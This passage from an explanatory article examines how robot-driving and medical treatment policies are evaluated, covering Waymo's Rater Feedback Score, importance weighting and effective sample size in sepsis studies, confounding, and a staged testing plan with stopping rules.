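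Xu and colleagues checked the ratings by making a simulated car follow the rated trajectories while other road users reacted. The trajectory rated highest was also the best by the simulator's measures, such as collisions and progress, 82% of the time. The trajectory closest to the recorded path was the best by those measures 51% of the time. This supports the raters' judgment of the three trajectories more than it supports the formula that extends their ratings to other plans.

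The braking car shows how the formula can go wrong. Suppose the top-rated trajectory brakes at 4 m/s² and stops 2 m short of the obstacle. A plan that brakes at 3.4 m/s² would need 3 m more to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at almost 3 m/s. Yet the plan is within the allowances at both times and scores 10.

Sun and colleagues found that plans with high scores often have such problems. They showed people a plan and the path the recorded driver took, and asked whether the plan added any threat. In 151 of Waymo's scenes, 65% of the plans from one leading policy added a threat, as did 51% of those from another. Even among the tenth of plans with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40% added a threat.

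Those percentages overstate how often the cars would crash, because the labellers were told to include every plausible future risk and many of the threats were forms of poor driving. Collision threats appeared in 17% of the first policy's plans and 9% of the second's. Labelling also takes skill. The three researchers who labelled the scenes agreed well with each other, but two people from outside the project were less consistent.

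Developers now train policies to raise the score itself, which makes the score a less independent test. *FROST-Drive* (2026) did this and placed third on Waymo's leaderboard, although its average distance from the recorded path was 3.6 m, compared with 2.6 m for the leader. By October 2026 the best published score was 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). The previous best was 8.079, and a difference this small is weak evidence of which policy is safer.

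The Rater Feedback Score is also an open-loop measure. The raters judge one plan from one recorded moment, so the score can't reveal errors that compound once the policy is driving. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but chose the measure because simulating realistic camera images takes a lot of resources.

### Judging a treatment from old records

Doctors can't test an unproven treatment policy on patients because it might kill them, and simulators of a whole patient are poor, so researchers start with records of patients whom clinicians have already treated.

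The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018 for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, describes how the system used past intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A critique soon questioned whether the system learns optimal treatment strategies at all. Records alone can't easily settle that question for this or any similar policy.

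The records contain outcomes only for the treatments that patients received. To judge a different policy, researchers give more weight to patients whose treatment matched it. This is importance sampling again, except that researchers can't choose which cases to collect. Suppose a policy always picks one treatment, and clinicians pick the same one half the time. About one record in 1,024 will match the policy on all ten of a patient's decisions. Of 10,000 patients, about ten count, and each gets a weight of 1,024. If three of those ten died, the policy's true death rate could be anywhere from 11% to 60%.

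Researchers measure this loss of information with the *effective sample size*,

(Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each patient. Ten equal weights give 10. One weight of 1,000 and nine of 1 give 1.02, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient.

Recent studies report effective samples nearly this small. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke. For one policy, 44,894 patients gave an effective sample of 93.6, or 0.21%, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), one learned policy had an effective sample of 1 patient out of 500, even with the ratio for each decision capped at 20. Lower caps would spread the weight over more patients, but the estimate would then be for a policy closer to what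 the clinicians were already doing.

A large effective sample doesn't remove *confounding*, in which something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors give a drug early to patients who look strong enough to benefit, but don't record that judgment. Those patients survive more often, so a policy that always gives the drug early appears to save lives even if the drug does nothing.

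### A successor to the AI Clinician

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy with a narrower task. Each hour, it decides whether to start vasopressin, a second drug for blood pressure, in patients already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

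The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, compared with 31% in practice, and would have started it at lower doses of norepinephrine. Its estimated reward, calculated with importance weighting, was higher than the clinicians'. In a separate analysis, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). For a patient with a 40% risk of death, that would mean a risk of about 35%.

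The result is encouraging but fragile. Changing how much the policy valued later outcomes moved the ratio to 0.91, with an interval consistent with no benefit. The result also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. They calculate that a hidden factor could explain the entire association if it made both death and agreement with the policy about 46% more likely. How sick a patient looks to an experienced doctor could plausibly have an effect that large.

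Kalimouttou and colleagues used only existing records and say that bedside use requires randomized trials, although *Transforming sepsis management* calls their study a prospective validation. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The study gives doctors a good reason to run a trial of earlier vasopressin, but not to let the policy prescribe it.

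### From records to supervised use

Each kind of test misses something, so it makes sense to start with tests that can't hurt anyone and, before seeing any results, to write down the conditions for stopping.

1. *Records.* Test the policy on held-out recordings, with separate results for each hazard. Before operating on live animals, Yee and colleagues required theirs to detect every closing of the jaws, to request cutting current wrongly at most 5% of the time, and to miss at most 30% of the needed requests. It scored 1.9% and 3.2%. The stricter limit on wrong requests makes sense because an unwanted burn is worse than a late cut. Stop if the policy misses a limit. For a treatment policy, also stop if the effective sample is too small to rule out serious harm.
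2. *Simulator.* Run closed-loop tests of every known hazard, using 3/n to decide how many. Stop if the upper bound on failures for any hazard exceeds the agreed limit. If the simulator can't represent a hazard, keep the policy away from it in later stages.
3. *Physical stand-in.* Use dead tissue, or a test track with virtual traffic. Stop if the machine does something the simulator didn't predict. On the dead rabbit, the network that infers the phase of the operation typically jumped to the final phase within about 11 seconds, which is why the surgeon chose the phase in the live animals.
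4. *Silent use.* Let the policy record what it would do while an expert does the real job. Other experts then review the disagreements without knowing the outcome. Stop if they find an action that could have caused serious harm. A treatment policy that passes still needs a randomized trial.
5. *Supervised use.* Give an expert control at any moment, and add automatic limits. Yee and colleagues set the robot to abort if an instrument strayed 5 mm from its trocar, and the largest error under the policy's control was 0.84 mm. End the attempt whenever a limit is reached. Suspend all use after a serious injury, or if takeovers exceed a number agreed beforehand.

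A retrained policy goes back to the first stage of testing. Takeovers should count as failures of the policy, even when nobody is hurt. If a surgeon supervises 300 operations without a serious injury, the team can say that the surgeon and the policy together seriously injure fewer than about 1% of patients. But if the surgeon had to take over in 30 of those operations, the policy alone might have injured up to 10% of patients.
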